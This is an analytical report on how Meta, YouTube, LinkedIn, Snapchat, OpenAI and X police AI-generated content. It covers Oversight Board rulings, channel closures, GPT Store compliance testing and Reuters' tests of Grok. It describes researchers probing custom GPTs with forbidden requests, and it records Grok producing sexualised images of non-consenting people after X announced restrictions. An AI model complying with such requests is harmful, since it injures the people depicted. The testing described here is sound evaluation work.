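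In March 2026 the Oversight Board agreed that Meta didn't have to remove the video, but held that it should have added a High Risk AI label. AFP's finding and the unrealistic white birds flying through the scene should have prompted Meta to consider one. The Board also objected that Meta hadn't itself assessed the video's risk of physical harm. Meta had decided there was no such risk because none of its Trusted Partners, outside organisations that warn it about dangerous content, had flagged the video. Many of these partners have told the Board that Meta now responds to them less. The Board's researchers found several unlabelled versions of the video on Meta's platforms weeks later.

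Some Board members thought a label wasn't enough and wanted Meta to show such videos to fewer people during a war. They worried about harms that Meta's definition of physical harm leaves out, such as making reliable information hard to find.

The video eventually came down for a different reason. After the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta found that one administrator had misrepresented their identity, another account belonged to someone whose account Meta had already disabled, and a third had used deceptive methods to increase engagement. Meta disabled all three accounts, which removed the page and the video. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, Meta's tipping programme. Meta could have discovered all this without deciding whether the video was AI-made, and the classifier's flag and the nine reports gave it a reason to look.

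### The councillor and the campaigner

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an album about a Labour councillor in Scotland who had supported housing for asylum seekers. One video, apparently AI-made, showed her saying that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape, because white people did too. The album also had a protest video with seemingly AI-generated audio, and an apparently real photograph that named her and several other women at a demonstration against the far right. The caption accused her of tax evasion without giving evidence. The user didn't disclose any use of AI, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician*.

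The councillor and another user reported the post for bullying and harassment. Meta's systems didn't prioritise either report for human review, and they didn't prioritise the two users' appeals either. The other user then took the case to the Board, warning that the post might endanger the councillor.

Meta's experts examined the post only then, and they decided that Meta had been right to leave it up without a label. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Its rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" doesn't protect adult public figures. The claim about rape concerned some refugees, so it didn't amount to calling all or most of them criminals. The video also seemed to be meant as comedy, which in Meta's view made it unlikely to deceive the public.

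Meta also told the Board that the post didn't need a High Risk label because it had attracted little engagement and the user hadn't posted it during an election or crisis. These tests exclude most fakes of local politicians, who rarely draw large audiences and spend most of their time in office between elections. A video with 5,000 views can still reach a good share of the people who might vote for or threaten a councillor.

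On 17 September 2026, in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech. The majority found that it accused refugees as a whole of serious crimes and predatory sexual behaviour. A minority disagreed, arguing that the video attacked the councillor's supposed views and that political speech deserves more protection. Both positions have some support, since the fake quotation refers to refugees without qualification but the rest of the album is plainly aimed at the councillor and her allies.

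The Board also considered what Meta should have done if the video hadn't been hate speech. The majority would have left it up with a High Risk AI label. One minority thought that label was too restrictive and preferred the AI Info label. Another minority would have removed the video, because the harm was serious and Meta applies so few labels in practice. On bullying, the Board agreed with Meta that the councillor had less protection because she was a public figure.

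The campaigner was not a public figure, but Meta's rules didn't protect her either. She had given a news interview as a volunteer for a group that works to improve women's health education. Someone used AI to turn the footage into a video in which she introduces herself as a newly appointed health official, exercises at a gym and gives dietary advice while eating junk food. It had over 5,000 views, and many of the comments ridiculed her weight and hijab.

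A user reported the video for bullying and later appealed. Meta's systems prioritised neither the report nor the appeal for human review, and the video had no AI label, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026). When the Board raised the case with Meta, the company found no violation. It accepted that viewers could take the contrast between exercise and junk food as a comment on the woman's looks, but the post contained no explicit statement that her appearance was inferior.

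Meta said the rule on manipulated imagery didn't apply because the woman hadn't reported the video herself and because the rule covers changes to how a person looks, not invented scenes of what the person does. The second reason matters more, because it means a report from the woman would have made no difference. The rule suits edited photographs of someone's face or body, but not generators that can show them doing or saying anything without changing their appearance.

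Requiring people to report such content themselves creates other problems. The abuse of the campaigner had spread across several platforms, so she would have had to keep searching for videos that mocked her. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*, the Board concluded in a June 2026 ruling on a sexualised AI video that ordinary people's only realistic way to show they hadn't consented was to report the content themselves. Meta also accepts evidence from the police or the media, but few private individuals can get either involved. Even a report from the person shown may go unread, as the councillor's did.

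Constantin (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board ordered Meta to remove the campaigner video on the same day as the councillor video. In *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), Meta promised to comply within seven days and, where it could, to act on identical content in the same context. If Meta's matching is as narrow as the Board suspected in the Haifa case, copies with a new caption across the picture may stay up.

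### Would a better detector have helped?

Meta needed a way to detect AI-made video. Outside audits had already found that it labelled few AI-made files, even when its own generator had made them. But detection was only one of the problems in these cases, which becomes clear if we imagine Meta fixing them one at a time.

| If Meta had changed only this | Haifa | Councillor | Campaigner |
|---|---|---|---|
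| Software recognises every AI-made video | AI Info label | AI Info label | AI Info label |
| A person reviews every report | Possibly a High Risk AI label | Probably no change | Probably no change |
| Staff judge videos as the Board did | No change unless someone sees the post | No change unless someone sees the post | No change unless someone sees the post |

With a perfect detector, the platform could have labelled all three videos as AI-made. A label might have been enough for some of the viewers who believed the Haifa footage, but it wouldn't have removed the other two videos. The people abusing the campaigner weren't necessarily deceived, and an AI label does little to help someone whom commenters are already mocking.

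Human review would have helped most with the Haifa video, since a reviewer could have escalated it during the war. The other two videos would probably have stayed up, because Meta's own experts found no violation in them. An ordinary reviewer following the same guidance would probably have reached the same conclusion, as would a language model with Meta's reading of the rules in its prompt. Meta's new system might solve the shortage of reviewers and still leave both videos up. To remove them, Meta would have had to change both how it chose posts for review and how it judged them.

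When a platform can't add reviewers, the shortage limits what a better classifier can achieve. In an invented example, a classifier flags 10,000 posts a day, half of them misinformation, and fact-checkers can review 1,000. If they choose posts at random, they find about 500 false ones. If an improved classifier catches twice as much misinformation with the same precision, the queue grows to 20,000 posts, but the fact-checkers still find about 500 false ones. They would find more if the classifier wrongly flagged fewer posts, or if the software put the most widely viewed posts first. The Haifa video was stuck in such a queue, and with 700,000 views it should have been near the front.

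Meta probably wouldn't have found the problem with how it judged these posts through its own tests. Before September 2026, Meta would have counted its decisions to leave up the councillor and campaigner videos as correct, but by the Board's standard both were missed violations.

These three rulings don't give an error rate, because the Board can't hear every appeal and favours cases that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. The three cases reached the Board only because a user kept appealing after Meta had refused to act. Chance also affects which cases it decides. It had to drop one about an AI-made video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar because the person who posted the video deleted it, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*. All three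 rulings also concern posts that Meta left up, so they don't show how often it wrongly removes AI-made videos.

Meta told the Board about three limits that affected every AI-made video on Facebook at the time, including the many that nobody appealed. Its software couldn't recognise AI marks in any video, fact-checkers had more posts than they could review, and only policy staff could add a High Risk label.

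### What the Board asked for and what Meta did

The Board made seven recommendations in the Haifa ruling, and Meta replied on 8 May 2026. Mansour, a Board co-chair, describes the replies in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. Meta declined to write separate rules for AI-made content. The Board had also recommended that Meta stop relying on outside partners to notice dangerous misinformation in a crisis, and Meta said its existing work already covered this. Before critical events, its staff and outside experts list false claims that could cause harm, and Meta can then enforce against those claims at scale. Mansour objected that this works only for crises Meta can predict.

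Meta said it had partly implemented three recommendations: showing users where content came from, improving detection across images, audio and video, and adding provenance data and invisible watermarks to the output of its own generators. It was still assessing whether it could use the High Risk labels more often and publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI use. These two measures matter most for a case like Haifa, where the uploader had good reason not to disclose AI use and only policy staff could apply the right label. Mansour noted that a few earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years. Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021 "in full or in part".

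The Board also specified what would count as proof that Meta had followed its advice. For the High Risk labels, it asked Meta to report how many it applied in each quarter of 2026. As with TikTok's label totals, this number wouldn't show what share of deceptive videos got a label, and the Board accepted that Meta might have no total to compare it with. Under a stricter condition for the detection tools, Meta would have to share performance data from before and after the improvements, broken down by language, country and whether the crisis protocol was active. Outsiders could then begin to check whether detection fails more often during a war or in less common languages.

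The September rulings added nine recommendations in total. In the councillor case, the Board's majority wanted Meta to use High Risk labels in more situations, limit the spread of deceptive AI content, impose heavier penalties on accounts that repeatedly share it and release more data on when it applies labels. The Board also asked Meta to prioritise AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

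Giving priority to reported AI content addresses the one failure common to all three cases. But Meta needs to know which reported videos are AI-made, and its software couldn't tell at the time of the Haifa ruling. Meta could let users say in their reports that a video is AI-made, but some would be wrong and others would say it to get their complaint read sooner. Priority also helps less as AI-made posts become a larger share of reports. Meta had until mid-November to respond, and its page on the campaigner case still had no replies in late October.

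Instagram's December penalties for unlabelled realistic AI videos partly achieve what the Board wanted, because they give uploaders a stronger reason to disclose. But they don't give anyone new authority to apply a High Risk label, and the three videos in these rulings were all on Facebook.

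## How YouTube polices mass-produced and impersonating AI video

Each of the Oversight Board's three rulings dealt with a single video. YouTube also has to judge whole channels, because some of its rules depend on how much a channel's videos resemble one another and why someone makes them. YouTube has repeatedly closed channels with huge audiences only after journalists reported on them. Other creators complain that YouTube's automated systems closed their channels even though they had broken no rules.

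### What YouTube allows

Creators can use AI on YouTube and still earn money through the Partner Program, which gives them a share of advertising and subscription revenue. They lose that income if their channel consists of "inauthentic content", YouTube's term for mass-produced or repetitive videos, whether or not anyone used AI to make them. YouTube called this "repetitious content" until July 2025. One example is AI-generated content made from generic templates without the creator's own insights. A channel can reuse its intro and format as long as the average viewer can clearly tell that the videos differ. Otherwise, the whole channel may lose its income.

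In July 2026 YouTube divided its inauthentic-content rule into three categories, which Tubefilter (2026) lists as generic or repetitive content, "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, and AI personas related to sensitive topics. The second category includes videos of distressed animals and their rescue, with or without AI. The third covers AI-generated characters who discuss subjects such as medicine, finance or law. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) presents this as a stricter policy, but a YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that the rules hadn't changed. Even if YouTube was already enforcing them this way, creators could hardly have known, because the earlier text mentioned neither animal rescues nor AI personas.

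Mass-produced videos can also count as spam, for which YouTube can remove a video, stop the channel's income or close the channel. YouTube's *Spam Policy* bans using AI or other automated tools to "churn out high volumes of similar content with minimal changes". An earlier version, *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies*, banned auto-generated content posted without regard for quality but didn't mention AI. A channel of AI slideshows built on one template could therefore break both the income rule and the spam rule, and the published text doesn't explain when YouTube will choose the heavier penalty.

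YouTube can also remove a channel for impersonation. Since August 2023, it has required fan channels to make clear in their name or handle that they don't represent the person or company they follow. Outsiders can't easily track how often YouTube removes channels for impersonation, because it now counts those removals under "Misinformation".

*YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in December 2026 YouTube began excluding fully AI-made songs from its music subscription payouts. The rule depends on how a song was made, not on whether it resembles others, so YouTube will have to distinguish fully AI-made tracks from those in which, for example, a person wrote the lyrics and a program sang them.

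### Why a channel is harder to judge than an image

To check for mass production, software has to compare a channel's videos with one another, whereas it can find a banned image by comparing each upload with a stored copy. Similarity alone isn't enough to decide whether a channel's videos are mass-produced. For example, two cooking channels could each publish 300 videos with the same music, opening and AI narrator, but one explains a new dish every time while the other reuses one script and changes only the ingredient. Software that compares pictures and sound might treat the channels alike. Comparing the scripts could distinguish them, but someone would still have to decide how much two scripts may share.

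YouTube's reviewers don't watch every video on a channel. They may focus on the channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and those with the most watch time. If a channel mixes original and templated videos, the decision can depend on which ones the reviewers watch.

The rules also refer to intent, requiring that videos be made for viewers' enjoyment or education, not for the "sole purpose of getting views". In September 2026 the news site Semafor exposed a network of "ghost creators", actors who posed as independent political commentators while reading AI-generated scripts. According to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026), the business was built to earn advertising revenue from partisan anger. Its founder, Caleb Chan, confirmed the details but described his work as exposing "hypocritical socialists". A reviewer could not tell from the videos which account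 of his motives was right. A visual detector would also have found little evidence of AI, because the people on camera were real.

Other violations depend on what viewers are likely to believe. *Rage-baiting YouTube videos falsely claim to expose police for arresting FBI agents* (Chen, 2025) describes a video with over 7 million views in which police handcuff a man whom the voiceover calls an FBI agent. The man, Atter Monydel, is a paramedic whom the officers had mistaken for a fugitive. The footage is real, so a reviewer or a model would need information about who Monydel is to detect the deception.

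Software can avoid some of these difficulties by examining groups of accounts. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Google researchers Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), describes a system that first links accounts that seem to share an origin. A classifier then looks for signs of mass-produced AI content, and a language model helps it keep up with new kinds of spam. If enough linked accounts use the same template, the system closes the whole group, according to Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels*. The classifier compares texts by meaning, so rewording a script doesn't necessarily hide the template.

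In six months the system closed 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups, an average of only 2.6 channels per group. The paper says this happened on a major online video platform, but Google hasn't confirmed that it was YouTube, according to Outlook Respawn. Jim Louderback, whose newsletter drew attention to the paper, warns that legitimate media companies also share templates, upload schedules and technical infrastructure across their channels.

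It's unclear how many of these groups a person looked at. The paper reports that automation saved about 83 hours of human review and halved the total, which would leave another 83 hours, or about six seconds for each of the 50,000 groups. Either people never saw most of the groups, or the reported saving covers a much shorter period than six months.

### Channels that journalists found first

Indicator, which carried out the labelling audits, also investigated YouTube channels. For the October 2025 report on police videos, Chen searched YouTube through its programming interface and found roughly 1,900 videos about officers arresting supposed FBI agents. Indicator identified 55 as false or misleading, and YouTube removed 13 channels in response. The remaining videos weren't necessarily accurate, so these figures don't show what share of the 1,900 was false or misleading. The 55 weren't necessarily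 all AI-made either, as Monydel's case shows.

In February 2026 Indicator identified 24 channels that mainly or exclusively posted AI-generated court scenes, legal stories or police footage, with over 1.7 billion views between them. Two channels showed a synthetic version of the former special counsel Jack Smith sitting at a desk and warning of legal trouble for Donald Trump and his allies. Some videos had YouTube's AI label, but others had no label, or one that wrongly described the AI content as "auto-dubbed". In Indicator's March audit, YouTube put its AI label on about half the files.

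Indicator reports that YouTube responded by banning six channels and demonetising four. If all ten were among the 24, YouTube took no action against the other 14. It may have decided that they followed its rules, which don't forbid invented court drama as such.

Semafor published *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026), its report on the ghost creators, on 2 September. By the following evening, YouTube had closed 20 channels for spam: 13 that Semafor had named and seven related ones. According to The Next Web, researchers at Riddance AI had been following the network since June, and YouTube had already removed several channels after a Semafor story in August.

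YouTube accepted that these channels broke its rules when it closed them, so it can't explain the delay as a disagreement with journalists over what counts as spam. Its systems may have missed the channels, or flagged them and nobody acted. YouTube may also have judged them more strictly once they were in the news. The seven extra channels suggest that YouTube could trace the network quickly once someone had identified the first ones.

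YouTube sometimes finds such channels before they are publicized. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, was still investigating AI-generated news aimed at Canadians when YouTube suspended most of the channels (*AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada*, 2025). The videos had already reached millions of people. DFRLab's later *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels that imitated news reports and sometimes included invented events.

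None of these investigations measures YouTube's recall, the share of violating channels that it catches, because journalists can watch only channels that are still online. Suppose 10,000 channels break the spam rule. A journalist could find 24 of them still online whether YouTube had closed 9,900 (99% recall) or only 1,000 (10% recall), and the two articles would look much the same. Like TikTok's label totals, the 130,000 closures in Google's paper don't show recall either.

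A more informative list is the video-editing company Kapwing's ranking, made before enforcement, of the 100 most-subscribed channels of "AI slop", a loose term for low-quality AI-made content. Net Influencer reports that 16 of these channels later disappeared or lost all their videos. The 16 had collected 4.7 billion views and earned an estimated $9.8 million a year. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, writes that YouTube terminated all 16. But only 11 were gone. The other five still existed without any videos, which their owners might have deleted themselves.

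YouTube therefore closed at most 16% of the list. This figure doesn't measure YouTube's recall, because Kapwing chose the channels using its own definition of slop, and some of the other 84 may comply with YouTube's rules. To measure recall, researchers could draw a random sample of new channels, judge them by the published rules and check some months later which ones YouTube had acted on. They would also need to find out which channels YouTube had demonetised, since those stay online.

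YouTube is sometimes slow to close channels it already knows about. Screen Culture and KH Studio made AI film trailers, often in a style that viewers could mistake for the real thing. YouTube reportedly removed both from the Partner Program in March 2025, and by May it had also stopped ad revenue on their owners' other channels, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube Takes Action Against Fake AI-Generated Movie Trailers* (2025). It closed the two main channels only in December, for spam and misleading metadata, according to Android Authority's *Sick of fake AI movie trailers on YouTube?* (2025). Their videos had over a billion views by then. YouTube had known about the channels for nine months, so a better detector would not have helped during that time.

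### Channels closed by mistake

In early November 2025, creators complained that YouTube had closed their channels for spam and then rejected their appeals within minutes. The complaints covered all kinds of content, and many came from people who said they had made their videos themselves.

Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* describes several disputed channel removals. YouTube restored the film channel Final Verdict and the true-crime channel The Dark Archive after their owners complained publicly. Enderman, a technology creator with 350,000 subscribers, said an automated system had closed the channel after linking it to an unrelated banned account. Another creator lost a channel with more than 100,000 subscribers over a comment posted from a different account at age 13. YouTube apologised and called that ban a mistake.

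The owner of Chase Car, a channel about electric cars, says an automated system stopped the channel's income, a human reviewer cleared the channel, and YouTube closed it for spam months later. A dispute body certified under EU law found the closure unjustified, but YouTube hadn't acted on that ruling by the owner's latest update. The owner's account doesn't establish Search Engine Journal's conclusion that an AI system can overturn a person's verdict. A person could have ordered the closure, and the reviewer may have considered only whether the channel could earn money.

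YouTube responded on 13 November. Its staff had spent a week reviewing hundreds of social media posts and the channels behind them, and had overturned only "a handful" of closures, according to PPC Land. YouTube said it had found no bugs. The channels that stayed closed included some that mass-uploaded auto-generated or low-value content and others that added shocking violence to the end of animated videos.

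YouTube also explained that creators have one year to appeal and get one review. Anyone who appeals again receives an automatic email stating that YouTube denied the previous appeal. This could account for some of the replies that arrived within minutes, but not for quick rejections of a first appeal. YouTube said it uses standard templates to answer large numbers of creators consistently, so a generic reply doesn't prove that no person looked at the case. But creators who receive one may not learn which videos caused the problem. YouTube said it was working on more specific explanations, with timestamps.

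The November review is weak evidence about how often YouTube is wrong. YouTube checked its own decisions and didn't publish how many channels it reviewed or how many decisions it reversed. It also looked only at creators who had complained on social media, who may have been more likely than others to have a good case, or better at attracting attention.

Google's paper reports a figure, an overturn rate below 1%, according to Fstoppers. Its meaning depends on the denominator. Fstoppers takes it as a share of all closures, which would allow up to 500 reversals among the 50,000 groups. If it is a share of appeals, and owners appealed in 5% of cases, there were 2,500 appeals and at most 25 reversals. The two readings also give very different chances of winning:

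| What "1% overturned" means, if 5% of groups appeal | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% of all closures | 500 | 20% |
| 1% of appeals | 25 | 1% |

Neither reading gives the share of closures that were wrong, because appeals never reveal every error. But most operators of spam networks probably know they broke the rules and don't bother to appeal, so a low appeal rate alone doesn't suggest many hidden errors.

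Creators can recover more easily from losing income than from losing a channel. They have 21 days to appeal a suspension from the Partner Program, and since July 2024 some have been able to appeal in the seven days before it takes effect. If the appeal fails, they can reapply to the program after 90 days. Under a pilot programme, the owner of a closed channel may be able to start a new one after a year, but without the old videos or subscribers.

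Creators who never show their faces also complain about YouTube's recommendations. Constantin reports that these now favour hosts who appear on camera, which hurts "faceless" channels even if people make everything on them. The ghost creators showed that a face is a poor sign of human work. These channels lose viewers, not their accounts, so counts of closures or successful appeals wouldn't reflect the harm.

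YouTube has also been testing a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. For a rule based on what the average viewer notices, a survey is a better fit than a visual detector. But viewers may mark down a video because they dislike its narrator or wrongly assume that AI made it. The survey has raised concerns that Google will use the ratings to train its video models.

### Searching for a copied face

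YouTube can detect impersonation more easily when it knows whose face to look for. In October 2025, it opened its likeness detection tool to Partner Program members, who enrolled by submitting an official photo ID and a short video of their face. The tool then searched uploaded videos for that face and showed the creator possible matches. The creator could ask YouTube to remove a video, and YouTube decided whether it broke the privacy rules. YouTube has since opened the tool to all users over 18, and Hutchinson reports that the company is now extending it to AI-generated copies of creators' content.

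The tool would have spared someone like the campaigner in the Oversight Board's case some of the searching, but only on YouTube and only if she had enrolled first. A match also doesn't show whether a video is fake or breaks YouTube's rules, because a creator's face also appears in their own videos, news reports and other people's commentary.

A wrong match takes up some of the creator's time, but the video is removed only if the creator asks and YouTube agrees. Missed fakes are the bigger risk, because an empty list of matches could mean either that no fakes exist or that the software didn't recognise them. Outsiders could test the tool by asking volunteers to enrol, uploading AI-made videos of them with their consent, and counting how many it finds. They would need to break down the results by generator and by the person's age, sex and skin colour.

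### Reports on LinkedIn, recommendations on Snapchat

Two other platforms acted against AI-made posts in summer 2026. On 30 July, LinkedIn added an option to report a post because it "seems like AI slop", according to *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026). Two days later, Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of short videos. Videos that people edit or enhance with Snapchat's own AI tools can still be recommended.

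LinkedIn's button collects readers' impressions, which may be the only practical signal for text because a paragraph copied from a chatbot carries no provenance data. But readers can mistake stiff writing for AI or use the button against someone they dislike. The reports would be more useful for choosing posts to review than for deciding which to demote.

Snapchat has to make a more definite decision about whether a video is AI-made, because its rule determines whether the video qualifies for recommendation. It can tell when someone used its own tools, but for other videos it has to find a mark showing AI use, trust the uploader or judge the picture. Gupta writes that both companies have built detection systems, but doesn't describe how they work or how often they are wrong. The article also relies on comments from the head of Billo, a marketplace that connects brands with human video creators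 and stands to gain if platforms restrict AI-made videos.

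## Companies that host what their own generators make

Snapchat can tell without a detector that a video came from its own AI tools. OpenAI and X have the same advantage, because OpenAI hosts chatbots that users build on its models, and X hosts images that users make with Grok, a chatbot from its affiliate xAI. Both companies can be certain that this content is AI-made, which many checks on Facebook and YouTube fail to determine. Even so, outside tests in 2025 and 2026 found a lot of content that appeared to break the companies' own rules.

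### Request, output and publication

If the same company owns the generator that made the hospital clip and the platform that hosts it, the company can check the user's request before the generator runs. The request describes the scene, so the company knows that nobody filmed it, and sometimes the user also reveals what the clip is for. If the user uploads a photo to be altered, the company can compare the two versions to see exactly what changed. A platform that receives only the finished clip or photo has to guess these details.

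The company can then check the output before the user sees it. This matters because a harmless request can produce a forbidden image by chance. If the user publishes the result, the company can check it again, this time taking into account the caption, the audience and any user reports.

Three checks should catch more violations than one check. If each missed 20% of violations, and their errors were independent, only 0.8% would get past all three. But the checks may share a model or a written policy, and then a violation that gets past one will probably get past the others. Adding checks can also block more permitted items. If each check independently stopped 2% of them, together they would stop almost 6%.

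People play little part in the earliest checks. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) explains that companies rely on automated moderation at this stage because generators show users their results immediately.

*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies disclose about these checks, using the policies of 14 American text and image generators collected in late 2024, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Midjourney and xAI's. Thirteen had rules about output, and ten had specific rules about requests. Only seven mentioned automated detection, and five mentioned human review, though the others may have used these checks without disclosing them. Thirteen included a warning that the output couldn't be guaranteed, and 12 made users ultimately responsible for it.

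### Testing chatbots in the GPT Store

OpenAI's GPT Store offers chatbots, called custom GPTs, that users have built on OpenAI's models. The builder writes instructions in ordinary language and can add documents or connect the chatbot to other services. OpenAI can read those instructions, but outsiders can only judge the chatbot by its answers.

Every custom GPT must pass a review that combines automated and manual checks before publication, according to *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025). Yet a search of the store for "girlfriend" turned up many romantic companions, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. The researchers built an automated test to measure how common such violations were.

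Their software searched the store for words connected with three rules. "Girlfriend" and "relationship" related to the ban on romantic companions, "hacking" and "coding" to a rule against compromising people's privacy, and "homework" and "exam" to a rule against academic dishonesty. It found 821 chatbots in under 25 minutes. The researchers dropped 19 that had no description and 20 whose tests failed for technical reasons, which left 782.

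GPT-4o then wrote test questions for each chatbot based on its title and description. Some were direct requests for something the rules forbade, while others put the request in a story or role-play. In the main test, the software entered five direct questions per chatbot on ChatGPT's website and recorded the answers.

GPT-4o also judged the answers. It received each question and answer with the relevant rule, and returned a verdict with a short reason. OpenAI's rules were too brief for consistent verdicts, so the researchers wrote longer versions with criteria and examples. They classed a chatbot as non-compliant if any of its five answers broke the rule.

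To validate the judge, three of the researchers labelled 30 question-and-answer pairs. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well they agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.83 for direct questions but only 0.13 for questions wrapped in a story, so the researchers left the story questions out of the main test. One researcher then labelled 40 pairs with direct questions, and the judge's verdicts matched 39 of those labels (97.5%).

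| Chatbots found by searching for | Share classed as non-compliant |
|---|---:|
| Romantic terms | 98.0% |
| Academic terms | About two-thirds |
| Cybersecurity terms | 7.4% |
| All 782 | 58.7% (459) |

The overall figure depends on what the researchers searched for, so it doesn't describe the whole GPT Store. If the three groups had been the same size, the figure would be about 57%. If half the chatbots had come from the cybersecurity search and a quarter from each of the others, it would be about 45%.

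The researchers also put the same questions to ChatGPT without customisation. Of the 688 sets of questions they could repeat, the custom chatbots had failed 382 (56%) and ChatGPT running GPT-4 failed 362 (53%). Most of the violations therefore came from OpenAI's own model. One popular chatbot, advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university essay on request. Its builder may never have intended this, and a reviewer who read only the builder's instructions would probably have found nothing wrong.

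ChatGPT's high failure rate may also mean that the researchers applied the rules more strictly than OpenAI did. OpenAI banned chatbots "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", but the longer version also counted romantic role-play as a violation. Though ChatGPT isn't dedicated to romance, it could fail that test by engaging in romantic role-play once. Similarly, a student can use an essay dishonestly, but someone else may want the same essay as an example.

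Chatbots advertised as girlfriends are clearer evidence against the store's review, since their names make their purpose obvious. Some also linked to outside services offering similar companions, which ChatGPT didn't do when asked the same questions. OpenAI could have found many of these chatbots with a keyword search, without a model judge.

Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their findings to OpenAI, which replied five days later, expressed interest and directed them to a public form for reporting chatbots one at a time. After another two weeks, seven of the chatbots they had reported were gone, or 1.5% if they had reported all 459.

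### How far to trust a model judge

The judge gave 39 correct verdicts out of 40, but because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from under 1% to about 13%. The sample also left out the kind of question people couldn't agree on, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judge handles hard cases.

Small errors matter more when one bad answer makes the whole chatbot non-compliant. If the judge wrongly flags a share *e* of acceptable answers, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a chatbot with five acceptable answers is

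1 − (1 − *e*)⁵.

With *e* at 2.5%, that is about 12%. The cybersecurity results suggest the judge did better than this, at least on the privacy rule. It flagged only 7.4% of those chatbots, so even if every flag had been wrong, *e* would have been about 1.5%. The academic results don't support the same conclusion, because the judge flagged most of those chatbots.

The judge could also have missed violations. GPT-4o wrote the questions, judged the answers and was one of the models behind custom GPTs at the time. If it had learned to treat a certain kind of answer as acceptable, it might have both given that answer and approved it. Using a model from another company as a second judge would have provided a useful comparison.

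A later paper, *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), tested chatbots against combinations of an organisation's rules and found that even strong annotators had difficulty judging the answers. The estimated error rates also varied with the judge's model family. A different judge might therefore have produced a total well above or below 58.7%, though it would be unlikely to erase the gap between romantic chatbots (98%) and cybersecurity ones (7.4%).

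Rodriguez and colleagues regard their total as a lower bound, because longer conversations or more devious questions could reveal more violations. The total is a lower bound only if the judge flagged little by mistake and the researchers interpreted the rules as OpenAI did.

A fallible judge can still help a company choose which chatbots people should review. The test cost $10.06, or about one cent per chatbot, whereas five minutes of a British moderator's time would cost about $1.25. At the test's price per chatbot, OpenAI could check a million chatbots for roughly $13,000. But if the judge wrongly flagged 12% of the compliant ones, people might have to clear up to 120,000 chatbots, which would cost up to about $150,000.

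The study first appeared in February 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o with much stronger models. Because most violations came from the underlying models, the study's percentages can't be applied to today's chatbots. The GPT Store was still running in May 2026, when OpenAI last updated *Transparency & content moderation*, its account of how it enforces its rules. OpenAI says its automated methods now include classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and comparisons with known files. Its staff "may review flagged content", and it can restrict a custom GPT or remove it from the store.

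That account doesn't mention a review before publication, so it's unclear whether every new chatbot still gets one. It also doesn't include how many chatbots OpenAI restricts or what share of its decisions are wrong. To update the 2025 result, researchers would need to repeat the test on current chatbots under current rules, preferably with several judges and a larger set of human verdicts.

### Grok's images and X's restrictions

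In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress or sexualise real people in photos, including children. Grok made the images and its account posted them publicly on X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, for a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

On 9 January 2026, Grok began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). People could still generate images in the separate Grok app without paying. The payment rule may have reduced the number of images, but it didn't check their content.

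On 14 January, X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", as quoted by DW. The measures applied to paying users too. X also announced blocks in places where such images are illegal, but did not name them. Gizmodo noted that the rules differed depending on whether someone tagged the Grok account in a post or opened the Grok tab on X.

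Reuters tested Grok soon after the announcement and again two weeks later. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain submitted photos of themselves and one another fully clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They posed as people seeking such pictures of friends, colleagues or strangers who hadn't consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* has the full account.

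| Dates in 2026 | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. The share of requests that succeeded fell in the second round, but with so few requests, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. The reporters may also have asked for different things. X and xAI didn't answer questions about whether they had changed the system between the two rounds.

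When Grok failed to produce what the reporters wanted, it labelled the request inappropriate in only seven cases. At other times it returned an error, gave no response or showed a different person, apparently AI-generated. Some of these failures may have been technical faults rather than policy checks.

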